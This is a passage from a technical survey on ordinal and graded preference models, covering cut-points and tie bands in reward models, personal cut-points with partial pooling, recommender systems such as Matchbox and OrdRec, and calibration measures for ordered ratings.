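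| Soft labels, cut-points fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Weights, cut-points fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Always "tie" | about 22% | about 55% | about 83% | about 1.4 |

Learning the cut-points together with the scores clearly predicts strength better than the constant answer. The other three methods do worse than the constant answer on every measure, so they are poor baselines.

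The problem seems more basic than badly placed cut-points. A prediction in the right direction is always within two levels of the label, because "slightly better" and "much better" are only two levels apart. The model trained with weights was within two levels on 44% of pairs. On the other 56%, it either reversed the preference or confused a tie with the strongest grade.

Overfitting is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models for one pass through the HelpSteer2 preferences, because further passes drastically raised the validation loss. Afsharrad and colleagues used five passes in this test and eight in the main experiments. They then fitted the cut-points on the training pairs, where an overfitted model's gaps are unusually wide and accurate. With weights, 69.3% of predictions were within one level on the training pairs and only 37.1% on the test pairs. The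 usual remedy is to fit the cut-points on pairs the reward model was not trained on.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting cut-points after training the reward model can't recover what joint training learns. Their result supports only the narrower claim that this approach fails when the scores are overfitted and the cut-points are fitted to the same training pairs. The distinction matters for personal cut-points because adding them to a frozen reward model would take much less compute than retraining it for each user.

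The "tie" category in this dataset is also odd, because a tie is a pair whose grades from different people average to zero. Wang and colleagues removed these pairs from the validation set, which left 352. The 448 test pairs appear to be the same set with the ties put back, which would make 96 of them (21%) ties. A model that predicts these ties correctly is predicting disagreement between people at least as much as equal quality.

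Afsharrad and colleagues also report higher figures on a different test, the HelpSteer3 validation data: about 55% exact and 85% within one level. The 85% that the paper's introduction gives for "held-out data" is the higher of the two results.

### Are the mistakes really 87% smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained two Llama reward models on HelpSteer2, one with the plain binary loss, which ignores the grades, and one with learned, symmetric cut-points. On RewardBench, the binary model put 433 pairs in the wrong order and the cut-point model 282, which is 35% fewer.

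That is a large improvement in ranking, but it comes from one run of each model. The count of 282 errors is also hard to reconcile with the main results. On 2,985 pairs, it would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but the same model, data and loss scored 84.3% in the main experiment. The benchmark's overall score averages four categories of unequal size, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

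When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, its errors were smaller. It scored the worse response 0.50 higher than the better one on average, compared with 3.83 for the binary model, a reduction of 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence of much better calibration and of safer rewards for reinforcement learning.

Raw gaps are weak evidence for that conclusion because the two models' scores can have different scales. Dividing all the binary model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without correcting any mistakes. The largest error was about 20 for the binary model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, roughly five times the average error in both cases, which suggests that scale explains much of the difference. The ordinal model also had a penalty on its cut-points that helped keep its scores small, while the binary model had no similar constraint. Wide scales are common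 in such models. For example, the best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

The difference does matter to anyone who reads the scores as probabilities. A gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction gives the wrong choice a 98% chance, while a gap of 0.50 gives it 62%. But a developer could divide the binary model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out pairs, which might remove most of the overconfidence. In reinforcement learning, rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point, which developers already tune. A fairer test, which Afsharrad and colleagues don't report, would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on correctly ordered pairs, or rescale both models on held-out data and then compare their calibration.

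### Comparisons against ratings

A developer could train on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same HelpSteer2 prompts and responses. For the ratings approach, they trained a regression model to predict helpfulness, coded from 0 to 4, by minimising squared error.

The regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The best model trained from scratch on comparisons, which used weights, scored 92.7. This difference is too small to favour either method. Wang and colleagues tested four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the highest score, so every result partly reflects luck. When they retrained another of their models without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, its score changed by 0.4.

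The two kinds of label contained different information. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave a score of 93.7. When Wang and colleagues replaced the comparisons with differences between the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. The order also mattered, since training on comparisons first and then on ratings gave only 92.2.

The regression model has an advantage for predicting satisfaction because its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, where 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. In the best comparison-trained model, by contrast, a RewardBench response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this difference. The regression model still treats the steps between ratings as equal. Level cut-points would avoid that assumption, but Wang and colleagues did not try them.

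### An ordinal score without graded labels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered scale in the model's output instead of the labels. For each response, a language model gives a probability to every whole number from 1 to 9. The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that its number is higher:

P(chosen wins) = Σ p_chosen(k) × P(rejected < k)

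Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7. The chosen response has the higher number in three of the four combinations, so its probability of outscoring the rejected one is 0.75. Training maximises this probability over about 130,000 binary pairs, without any grades or learned cut-points. Replacing the loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% on each benchmark. An ordinal output may therefore help ranking a little, but this comparison doesn't test the value of asking people for grades.

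A second version adds labels of "bad", "normal" or "good" for single responses. Training pushes bad responses towards scores of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. These boundaries give the scores an absolute meaning and work like level cut-points that the developer sets by hand and applies to everyone.

Calibration also improved. On RewardBench, with the scores grouped into the same three quality levels, the calibration error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% with the quality labels. The paper doesn't report this error for a Bradley–Terry model, so the improvement could come from preference training in general rather than from this particular loss.

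A role-play test came closer to practical use by having a reward model pick the best of 5 to 10 responses to each of 500 questions. With only role-play training data, the pick was good 48.6% of the time for Bradley–Terry, 49.3% with a margin, 49.4% for the ordinal model and 50.7% with quality labels, compared with 25.5% for random picks. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the methods are too small to rank them. Adding general preference data raised the ordinal model to 54.1%, a bigger change than switching losses made.

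### Ties and the language model trained afterwards

Most of the evidence on the language models themselves comes from DPO. DPO scores each response by dividing its probability under the language model being trained by its probability under the original model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. It puts the difference between two responses' scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly.

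The language models that Wang and colleagues trained with binary labels, margins and weights scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, with standard errors of about 1.7. These differences were as small as those on Arena Hard. The way people gave the labels made more difference. When the training pairs came from subtracting ratings instead of from direct comparisons, the AlpacaEval score fell to 32.6 and the Arena Hard score fell from 52.8 to 47.7. The training algorithm made the most difference, since two reinforcement learning algorithms using the same reward model produced language models that scored 58.6 and 85.0 on Arena Hard.

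Other studies replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with a model of ties, but they fix the width of the tie band instead of learning it. Chen and colleagues found that training with tie models gave outputs about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, but kept the language model closer to its starting point.

The tie models also became better at telling a clear preference from a tie, which is a limited form of predicting strength. On new translations, half of them clear pairs and half ties, the Rao–Kupper version was right 73.1% of the time. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs was right 60.1% of the time and recognised a third of the ties. Adding ties labelled as wins to its training data raised its accuracy to 67.0%. So about half of the gain came from including the tied pairs, and the rest from labelling and modelling them as ties.

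This improvement remains when the scores are rescaled. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, or 1.6 times the average gap on clear pairs. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3, or 0.45 times that model's average gap on clear pairs. However, the clear pairs were the best and worst of 32 translations by an automatic metric, and human grades are likely to be harder to predict.

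*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of tie model, with cut-points at ±0.5. They trained Mistral and Llama language models on 20,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, counting equal scores as ties, and varied the share of ties from none to 30%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives a mark out of 10 to answers to 80 two-part questions, Mistral did best without ties, scoring 6.74 against 6.46 for ordinary DPO. Without ties, the method is DPO with a margin of 0.5, so modelling ties can't explain that gain. As ties replaced clear pairs, Mistral's score fell to 6.24, and its lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 0.28 to 0.10. Llama did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 against 6.73 for ordinary DPO, but was no better than ordinary DPO with 30%.

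Guo and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' answers and can declare a tie. Training on data with 17% ties, instead of none, raised the tie model's ranking accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% and its score on MT-Bench, which measures answer quality, from 5.52 to 5.83. Ordinary DPO has to treat each tie as a win for one side. With the same change in data, its ranking accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, but its MT-Bench score rose from 5.50 to 5.71, so most of the gain in answer quality appeared without a tie model. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence for either method.

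## How are cut-points fitted for each user?

Suppose two users perceive the same gap of 1 between two responses. One calls any difference within ±0.5 a tie, and the other calls any difference within ±2 a tie. With logistic noise, the user with the narrow band answers "tie" 20% of the time and the user with the wide band 68%. A model that uses the same tie band of ±1 for both users predicts 38% for each.

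Such a model gets the gap between responses wrong as well as the ties. Because it can't widen anyone's band, it can only fit many ties by moving the two responses closer together. If it fits a separate gap to each user's answers and keeps the band at ±1, the estimated gap is 1.3 for the user with the narrow band and 0.5 for the user with the wide one. The second user then seems almost indifferent between the responses, even though both users see the same difference between them.

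Methods commonly use one tie band for all users. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long answers to research questions, treats two answers as tied when a model's scores for them differ by less than a threshold. It chooses the threshold that brings the share of ties closest to the overall share in the human data. For the two users above, that overall share would be 44%, which is far from each user's own share. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* lets the tie parameter vary by pair of chatbots, but not by the person answering.

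### A likelihood with personal cut-points

In the ordered logit model, personal cut-points only require one more subscript. If user u compares two responses with a gap of s, the probability of grade k is

P(u answers k) = σ(c_(u,k) − s) − σ(c_(u,k−1) − s)

The loss is again −log P, summed over every user's answers. For star ratings, s is the score of a single response instead of the difference between two scores. A five-grade comparison scale with symmetric cut-points requires fitting two numbers per user. A five-star scale requires four, because its cut-points need not be symmetric.

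The scores can also be shared or personal. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives every user a separate reward function but keeps the Bradley–Terry model, so users differ in what they like but not in how they use a rating scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models differences between annotators with a "rationality scale" that multiplies the gap between two responses' scores. The larger the scale, the more consistently an annotator picks the better response.

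A multiplier on the gap can't replace a personal tie band. With a band of ±0.5, even a user who can't perceive the gap at all answers "tie" only 24% of the time, so no positive multiplier can produce the 68% in the example.

Cut-points only have meaning relative to the scores, and a model usually has to learn both. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem, in which all users agree on the order of the items and each user likes every item whose score exceeds a personal threshold. Recovering the order is still difficult when the scores and thresholds are both unknown, because a user's likes separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between their scores. If 100 items and the users' thresholds are evenly spread, this is true of about one user in 100 for neighbouring items. Differences in strictness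 are therefore useful for ranking. If everyone had the same threshold and answered without noise, their likes would sort the items into two groups but give no information about the order within each.

### Separate fits, shrinkage and sparse deviations

The simplest method fits each user's cut-points to that user's answers alone. It works well for users who have answered hundreds of questions, but the estimates are very noisy when there are few answers.

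The noise in a user's estimated cut-point can be roughly calculated from the number of answers, n. Each answer shows only whether the perceived gap fell above or below a given cut-point, so it amounts to a binary label, which carries Fisher information of at most 0.25. The variance V of the estimated cut-point is therefore about 4/n at best, and four answers give a standard error of about 1. If users' true cut-points also have a standard deviation of 1 around the population average, four answers from a user predict that user's cut-point no better than the average does.

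Partial pooling combines the two. It assumes that users' cut-points follow a normal distribution with some mean and a variance of τ², and uses this as a prior for each user. If the user's own estimate is also roughly normal, the best compromise is

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × population average, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Say the average user's tie band ends at 1, and the estimate from one user's answers alone is 2. With τ² = 1 and four answers, V is 1 and w is 0.5, so the pooled estimate is 1.5. With 12 answers, V is 0.33 and w is 0.75, so the pooled estimate is 1.75.

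| Answers from the user | Weight on own estimate | Typical error, separate fit | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no estimate | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Pooling helps a lot when a user has given four answers, but hardly at all when they have given 36. The weight on a user's own answers also depends on how much users really differ. If τ², the variance between users, were 0.25 instead of 1, 12 answers would get a weight of only 0.43.

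A developer can estimate τ² from the users with plenty of answers. The variance of these users' separately estimated cut-points is roughly τ² + V, so subtracting V leaves about τ². Fitting τ² and the individual cut-points together by maximising a single likelihood is a mistake, because the likelihood can grow without limit when every user's cut-point is set to the average and τ² shrinks to zero.

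In training, the normal prior becomes a penalty equal to the squared distance between a user's cut-point and the average, divided by 2τ². The penalty moves every user's cut-point part of the way towards the average, even when the user really is unusual.

The other option is a sparse method, which treats each cut-point as a common value plus a deviation and assumes that most deviations are zero. It uses a penalty proportional to the size of the deviation, not its square, which sets small deviations to exactly zero. With V = 1 and a penalty of strength 1, a user whose own estimate is 1 above the average is assigned the average, and a user who is 3 above keeps a deviation of 2. Under the normal prior with τ² = 1, they would keep deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. The sparse method suits a population in which nearly everybody uses the scale alike and a few people don't. If strictness varies smoothly,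 like height, it wrongly treats many mildly strict people as average.

### How many answers does a cut-point need?

The figure of 4/n applies to a single boundary in the most favourable position, where the answers split evenly on either side. A symmetric tie band needs fewer answers, because answers on both sides help estimate the same number. For a band of ±1, V is about 1.6/n when the gaps are zero and 1.8/n when they are 1. Twelve answers on close pairs would then get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.75.

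It rises to 5.6/n when the gaps are 3, because a person who sees a large difference will rarely call it a tie, whatever their tie band. So close pairs are best for learning where someone's ties end, and clear pairs are better for learning where "much better" begins. If someone has only compared very unequal responses, their tie band could still be almost unknown after dozens of answers.

*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, gives an idea of how many answers a developer may have per person. Its annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5, then compared them on a five-step scale that included a tie. A full evaluation had 800 samples and an average of 65 annotators. If each sample went to one annotator, each person made about 12 comparisons and gave 24 ratings. Twelve comparisons are enough for a useful estimate of one or two cut-points with pooling,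 but too few for much confidence in cut-points fitted to each person separately.

### New users and unused grades

Under partial pooling, a user with no answers gets the population's average cut-points, but predictions should also account for uncertainty about that user's own cut-points. If a response scores 1 above the average cut-point for "satisfied", using only the average gives a 73% chance that a new user is satisfied. Averaging over the user's possible cut-points, with τ² = 1, lowers this to 70%.

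Cut-points are harder to fit for a user who has never chosen one of the grades. If someone has never given five stars, fitting their cut-points separately pushes the one below five stars to infinity, because every increase makes the observed ratings slightly more probable. If the unused grade is in the middle of the scale, the cut-points on either side of it meet, leaving no range of scores for that grade. In both cases the model gives the grade a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite the first time the user chooses it.

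A prior keeps the cut-point finite. Suppose the average top cut-point is 2, τ² is 1, and a user rates several responses that all score 1. Before any ratings, the predicted chance of five stars is 27%. If the user never gives five stars, the most probable cut-point rises to 2.65 after four ratings, 3.2 after 12 and 4.6 after 100, so the predicted chance of five stars on the next response falls to 16%, 10% and 3%. After only four ratings, 16% seems much more reasonable than the 0% that an infinite cut-point would give.

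The cut-points also have to stay in order for every user. Putting a normal prior on the logarithms of the distances between adjacent cut-points guarantees this. A normal prior on the cut-points themselves doesn't, particularly when an unused grade lets two of them move close together.

### Matchbox: uncertain cut-points that can drift

*Matchbox* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2009) describes a recommender system built at Microsoft Research that keeps a probability distribution for each user's cut-points. The system represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers called traits. It multiplies the matching traits and adds the products to measure how well the item suits the user. The score is this sum plus a bias, based on known features of the user and the item, and normally distributed noise.

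For a five-star scale, Matchbox stores a mean and a variance for each of a user's four cut-points. Each cut-point has its own noise, so the probability of a rating for a given score is a product of four yes-or-no terms, much as in the all-threshold loss. These probabilities need not sum to 1, because noise can put the cut-points in the wrong order.

When a rating arrives, Matchbox updates the user's traits, the item's traits, the bias and the cut-points together. A surprising rating changes each value roughly in proportion to how uncertain the system was about that value. If a newcomer gives two stars to a film almost everyone loves, much of the correction goes to the newcomer's cut-points and traits. If a user with a long history gives two stars to a film nobody else has rated, most of it goes to the film's traits.

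Matchbox can process the ratings in a single pass, using its beliefs after one rating as the prior for the next. This makes it easy to let the cut-points change over time. At each time step, such as a day, the system adds a small constant γ² to the variance of every cut-point:

new variance = old variance + γ²

The mean stays the same, so the system doesn't predict that the user will become stricter or more lenient. Only the variance grows, which gives later answers more influence. For example, in the earlier table, 12 answers leave a pooled variance of 0.25. Four more answers on the same day would get a weight of 0.2. If γ² is 0.01 per day and the user is away for 75 days, the variance grows to 1, and the same four answers get a weight of 0.5.

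This kind of drift doesn't pull estimates back towards the population average, so after a long enough absence, the estimate for an existing user is less certain than the estimate for a new one. A developer could avoid this by letting the mean move slowly back towards that average and capping the variance at τ².

Stern and colleagues give anchoring as a reason for drift, because people who have just given several high ratings tend to give another. But daily steps are too slow to follow an effect that comes and goes within one sitting. Stern and colleagues don't report a test of drift on its own, so it is unclear how much drift improves predictions.

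### Why did Matchbox do so well on MovieLens?

Stern and colleagues tested Matchbox on about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. They trained it on 90% of the users, gave it either 5% or 75% of each remaining user's ratings, and measured its average error on the rest of their ratings. The best earlier result, by Lam and colleagues, was an error of 0.6927 stars with 75% of the ratings.

With personal cut-points, Matchbox beat that figure even without traits. This version couldn't learn that one person likes westerns and another prefers musicals. It still had a bias for each user and each film, as well as features such as age, job and genre, so the result can't be attributed to the cut-points alone.

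Stern and colleagues explain the result with the rating histograms of four randomly chosen users. One never gave five stars, while two others gave five stars more often than any other rating. Each user mostly used only a few of the five ratings. A bias can raise or lower a user's ratings overall, but it moves all four boundaries between ratings by the same amount. Cut-points can also widen the range for one rating and narrow it for another, so they can represent someone who gives almost everything a 3 or a 4.

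Stern and colleagues compared personal cut-points with treating the stars as ordinary numbers. They did not test one set of cut-points for everyone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from making the cut-points personal.

The two versions also differed in that Matchbox predicted the median of the possible ratings with cut-points and the mean without them. The median gives the smallest average absolute error. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of giving a film two stars, a 20% chance of three, 60% of four and 10% of five. Predicting the median, 4, gives an average error of 0.50, while predicting the mean, 3.7, gives 0.62, even though both come from the same distribution. The average errors that Stern and colleagues plot all lie between about 0.60 and 0.73, so a difference of this kind could account for much of the improvement.

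Their results on about 100 million Netflix ratings fit this suspicion. They measured root mean squared error, for which the mean is the best prediction, and Matchbox predicted the mean. With 30 traits and several passes through the data, its error was 0.914, the same as that of a similar model by Lim and Teh, which treats the stars as numbers with normal noise. The best Matchbox result was 0.910, using 50 traits. The Netflix results therefore gave little sign that personal cut-points improved the predicted average.

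The MovieLens results were encouraging for new users. With both the extra features and the cut-points in use, Matchbox had a lower error after seeing 5% of a user's ratings than Lam and colleagues had after 75%. People in that dataset gave 166 ratings on average, so 5% is about eight. The same doubt about medians applies here.

### OrdRec: a distribution for every rating

Yehuda Koren and Joe Sill introduced OrdRec in 2011. It adds personal cut-points to an existing recommender model. That model scores each user-item pair, and OrdRec turns the score into a probability for each rating. In *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback* (2013), Koren and Sill argue that treating ratings as ordered answers allows users to have different internal scales.

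Ackerman, in a thesis at Arizona State University, describes how OrdRec keeps each user's cut-points in order. It adds an exponential at each step, as Afsharrad and colleagues do, starting from a lowest cut-point t_1 that can take any value:

t_(r+1) = t_r + exp(β_r)

Stochastic gradient descent fits t_1 and the β values together with the underlying model by raising the likelihood of the observed ratings. (Ackerman describes the noise as normal. The retest below describes it as logistic. The two curves are nearly the same shape after rescaling, so this should make little difference.)

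The next table shows what the cut-points add to a predicted average. Both users have a score of 0 for the same film.

| User's cut-points | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 2, 4 | 2% | 10% | 76% | 10% | 2% | 3 |
| −1, −0.3, 0.3, 1 | 27% | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% | 3 |

OrdRec gives three stars a high probability for one of these users and spreads the probability widely across the ratings for the other, whereas a system that predicts only averages would treat them alike. To rank two items for a user, OrdRec takes the difference between their predicted probabilities at each rating and learns how much weight to give each difference.

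Koren and Sill report that OrdRec's confidence estimates were more accurate than earlier ones on Netflix and Yahoo! Music data. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*, tested OrdRec again on MovieLens 10M, which has 69,878 users, 10,677 films and ten possible ratings from half a star to five stars. They compared it with matrix factorisation, a standard recommender model that predicts one number for each user and film. They also built a version of OrdRec in which the distances between cut-points depend on the film as well as the user.

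Their own method replaces the logistic curve with a beta distribution, which stays within a fixed range and can be wide for one film and narrow for another. In the version shown here, its bands also depend on the user and the film. The table converts their average log-likelihoods into the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to the actual rating. The last column shows the correlation between a model's uncertainty about a rating and the size of its error.

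| Model | Exact rating predicted | Typical probability of actual rating | Root mean squared error | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 29.2% | 13.5% | 0.780 | none available |
| OrdRec, bands by user | 23.2% | 15.2% | 0.782 | 0.16 |
| OrdRec, bands by user and film | 41.9% | 20.8% | 0.777 | 0.18 |
| Beta distributions | 43.6% | 23.9% | 0.776 | 0.33 |

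When its bands depended only on the user, OrdRec gave the actual ratings somewhat higher probabilities than matrix factorisation did, but it predicted the exact rating less often. It did far better on both measures when the bands also depended on the film. The root mean squared error, which measures only how accurate the predicted average is, changed little in either case.

The poor result for the original OrdRec is surprising. MovieLens users choose whole stars much more often than half stars, and user-specific cut-points should be able to represent this habit.

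A lack of pooling may explain the result. Users in this dataset have about 140 ratings on average, and films have more than 900. The original version had to estimate the rarity of half stars separately for each of the 69,878 users, while the other version could estimate it for each film from hundreds of people's ratings. If that is the reason, common cut-points plus personal deviations might have worked nearly as well, but Knyazev and Oosterhuis didn't try this. Their training method may also have contributed. They stopped training and chose settings according to root mean squared error, which depends little on whether the width of a band is right.

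Knyazev and Oosterhuis also simulated a service that sends a limited number of film recommendations, with at most one per user. The service picks the pairs of user and film that seem most likely to result in a rating of at least 4.5 stars. With 1,000 recommendations, 88.9% were successful under matrix factorisation, 93.2% under OrdRec with bands by user and film, and 94.9% under the beta distributions. The service could only choose films that the users had rated, so success would probably be lower in practice. But for this task, a predicted distribution is more useful than a predicted average.

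Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in User Feedback*, are more sceptical about OrdRec. People give different ratings when asked about the same item again, so even a perfect system would make errors. Jasberg and Sizov calculate how much this variation could shift a system's root mean squared error by chance. They conclude that OrdRec was neither better nor worse than most of its rivals in the original tests on Netflix and Yahoo! Music data, though one rival did significantly worse than OrdRec on one of the two Yahoo! datasets.

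Their calculation is hard to reconcile with the amount of data. By their formula, chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, and Netflix's public test set has 1.4 million. Even if a person's repeated ratings had a standard deviation of a full star, the 95% range would be only about 0.002 wide. Yet elsewhere they treat Netflix scores of 0.8647 and 0.8800 as indistinguishable. They don't state how many ratings they assumed, but a range wide enough to cover that difference would require far fewer. The test also provides little evidence about cut-points, since a model can predict the same average as its rivals and a much better distribution.

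### iSplit LBI: a personal tie band for comparisons

Matchbox and OrdRec fit level cut-points to ratings of single items. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *iSplit LBI*, fit gap cut-points to comparisons. People in their datasets choose one of two items or decline to choose, which counts as a tie. User u answers "tie" when the perceived gap lies between −λ_u and λ_u. Both the scores and the tie band consist of a common value plus a personal deviation:

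scores of user u = common scores + deviation
λ_u = common λ + deviation

The method penalizes all of a user's deviations from the common values as a group, so each user either keeps all the common values or gets a full set of personal ones. Fitting starts with every user at the common values and gradually relaxes the penalty, using cross-validation to decide when to stop. Users whose answers conflict most with the common pattern get personal values first, which also helps identify careless or malicious annotators.

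Sparse deviations alone would ignore small but real differences among the remaining users. Xu and colleagues add a second set of deviations that can take any value, with a squared penalty on their distance from the sparse ones. They use the sparse set to detect unusual people and the second set to predict answers. The method combines sparse deviations with something close to partial pooling. It also keeps every λ_u above a small positive minimum, so the band of a user who never answers "tie" can't shrink to zero.

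The tests of the method used simulated answers and two sets of real ones. In the first real dataset, 91 people judged which of two faces looked older, using 25 photographs. In the second, 340 people chose which of two universities they would rather attend, from a list of 261, and could answer "I cannot decide". The table compares the method with the best model that used one ranking for everybody. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to each of the three possible answers (the first option, the second option or a tie).

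| Dataset | Answers per person | Correct, personal | Correct, shared | Macro-F1, personal | Macro-F1, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 200 to 400 | 83.4% | 80.1% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Age of faces | about 105 | 77.9% | 74.1% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Universities | about 32 | 64.9% | 55.2% | 0.65 | 0.51 |

These figures are medians over 20 random splits of the simulated data, and the table for each real dataset has the same form. On both real datasets, the personal model's worst result was better than the shared model's best, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to how the data happened to be split.

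The method lets both the scores and the tie band vary from person to person, and Xu and colleagues don't test either change alone. On the universities data, however, most of the improvement came from recognising ties, with only a small gain on wins and losses. The number of answers also makes the tie band a likely cause of the improvement. Thirty-two comparisons can include at most 64 of the 261 universities, so a typical person's answers give no direct information about their opinion of most of the list, but all 32 help to estimate their tie band.

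In this dataset, a person's tie band may reflect how few of the universities they know, as well as how large a difference they ignore. "I cannot decide" could mean that two universities seem equally attractive, or that the person has never heard of either. Someone who knows few foreign universities would therefore get a wide band, even if they see large differences between the ones they do know. The wide band still improves predictions of when that person will decline to choose.

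### Personal cut-points in reward models

No reward model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to fit each annotator's own cut-points to graded comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set for all annotators, and the personalised reward models described above have no cut-points. The evidence that personal cut-points can be fitted therefore comes mainly from people's judgements of films, faces and universities. In that data many people judge the same items, which is rare in preference data for language models.

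A reward model could partly make up for this, because it computes scores from the text and so can compare annotators who judged different responses. A developer could start with a reward model and a set of graded comparisons that it was not trained on:

1. Compute the score gap for each comparison.
2. Fit a common set of symmetric cut-points, and a constant that rescales all the gaps, to everyone's answers.
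3. Estimate how much the cut-points vary between annotators, using those with the most answers.
4. Fit each annotator's cut-points with a prior centred on the common ones.

This would work less well for annotators whose preferences differ from the reward model's scores. If the model weights layout heavily and an annotator cares little about it, the model will give very different scores to responses that the annotator considers equal, and the annotator's fitted tie band will be wide.

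The prior can differ between groups of users. For HelpSteer3, a developer could estimate average cut-points for each of the two companies that supplied annotators, and shrink each annotator's cut-points towards their own company's average. A new annotator would then start with their company's average cut-points instead of the whole population's. Since the two companies' annotators judged different prompts, this would be safe only if the reward model's gaps were equally accurate for both kinds of prompt.

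## What do a user's own cut-points change in predictions of satisfaction?

Suppose a response has a score of 1, and user A's cut-point for satisfaction is 0 while user B's is 2. With logistic noise, the chance of satisfying A is σ(1 − 0), or 73%, and the chance of satisfying B is σ(1 − 2), or 27%. If users like A and B are equally common, the best single cut-point is 1, which gives a prediction of 50% for everyone. That prediction is calibrated on average, because half of the users will be satisfied, but it is 23 points off for each user.

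This matters when a system acts on the prediction. Suppose a chatbot can either send its answer immediately or first ask a clarifying question, after which the answer is sure to satisfy. The question takes one minute of the user's time, and an unsatisfactory answer wastes three. Sending the answer immediately is better if the chance of satisfaction, p, is above 67%, because the expected loss of 3(1 − p) minutes is then less than 1. The chatbot questions both users if it relies on the pooled prediction, but only B if it uses personal cut-points, which reduces the average time lost from 1 minute to 0.9.

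Such a decision needs a probability and not just an average rating. If four stars or more counts as satisfied, an ordinal model gives

P(user u gives at least 4) = σ(s − c_(u,3))

where s is the response's score and c_(u,3) is the user's cut-point between three and four stars. The two users in the OrdRec example had the same predicted average of 3, but their chances of giving at least four stars were 12% and 43%.

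### Measuring calibration on an ordered scale

A five-star prediction contains four yes-or-no predictions: at least two stars, at least three, at least four, and five. Some can be well calibrated while others are not. For example, a model can predict the right share of ratings of four or more but far too many fives. The binning method used for binary predictions can check each of the four separately. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) does much the same for medical outcomes, with a separate calibration curve for each boundary between outcome categories.

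A forecast can be well calibrated at every boundary and still be uninformative, as the 50% prediction for A and B shows. Two other measures also reward a model for telling cases apart. The log score is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual rating, which training also minimises. The ranked probability score is the sum, over all boundaries, of the squared difference between the predicted probability of exceeding the boundary and the outcome (1 if the rating exceeded it, 0 if it didn't). Some versions divide this sum by the number of boundaries. Lower is better for both scores, and both are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

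The ranked probability score penalizes a forecast more when it puts probability on ratings further from the user's actual rating. Suppose a user gives four stars. One forecast is 50% for four stars and 50% for five, and another is 50% for four stars and 50% for one. Both have a log score of 0.69, but the ranked probability score is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

In a five-star version of the opening example, A has cut-points at −2, −1, 0 and 2, and B has cut-points at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The response still scores 1.

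| Forecast | Overall calibration error at each boundary | Average log score | Average ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same averaged distribution for both users | 0 | 1.55 | 0.73 |
| Each user's own distribution | 0 | 1.42 | 0.62 |

The usual calibration error can't distinguish the two forecasts, while both scores favour the personal one.

### Checking calibration within users

Most users give too few ratings for us to measure calibration reliably by computing an error for each user and averaging the results. Suppose a model correctly gives a user a 70% chance of satisfaction with each of 20 responses. By luck alone, the share that satisfies the user will typically differ from 70% by about 8 points, so even a perfect model would seem to have a within-user error of about 8 points.

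Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they test a risk model at many hospitals. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (Barreñada, 2025) compares three ways to estimate how calibration varies between clusters such as hospitals. In simulations, a mixed model that partially pools the clusters' deviations came closest to the true curves, both overall and for individual clusters. With limited data, an ordinary curve that ignored the clusters had a similar calibration error.

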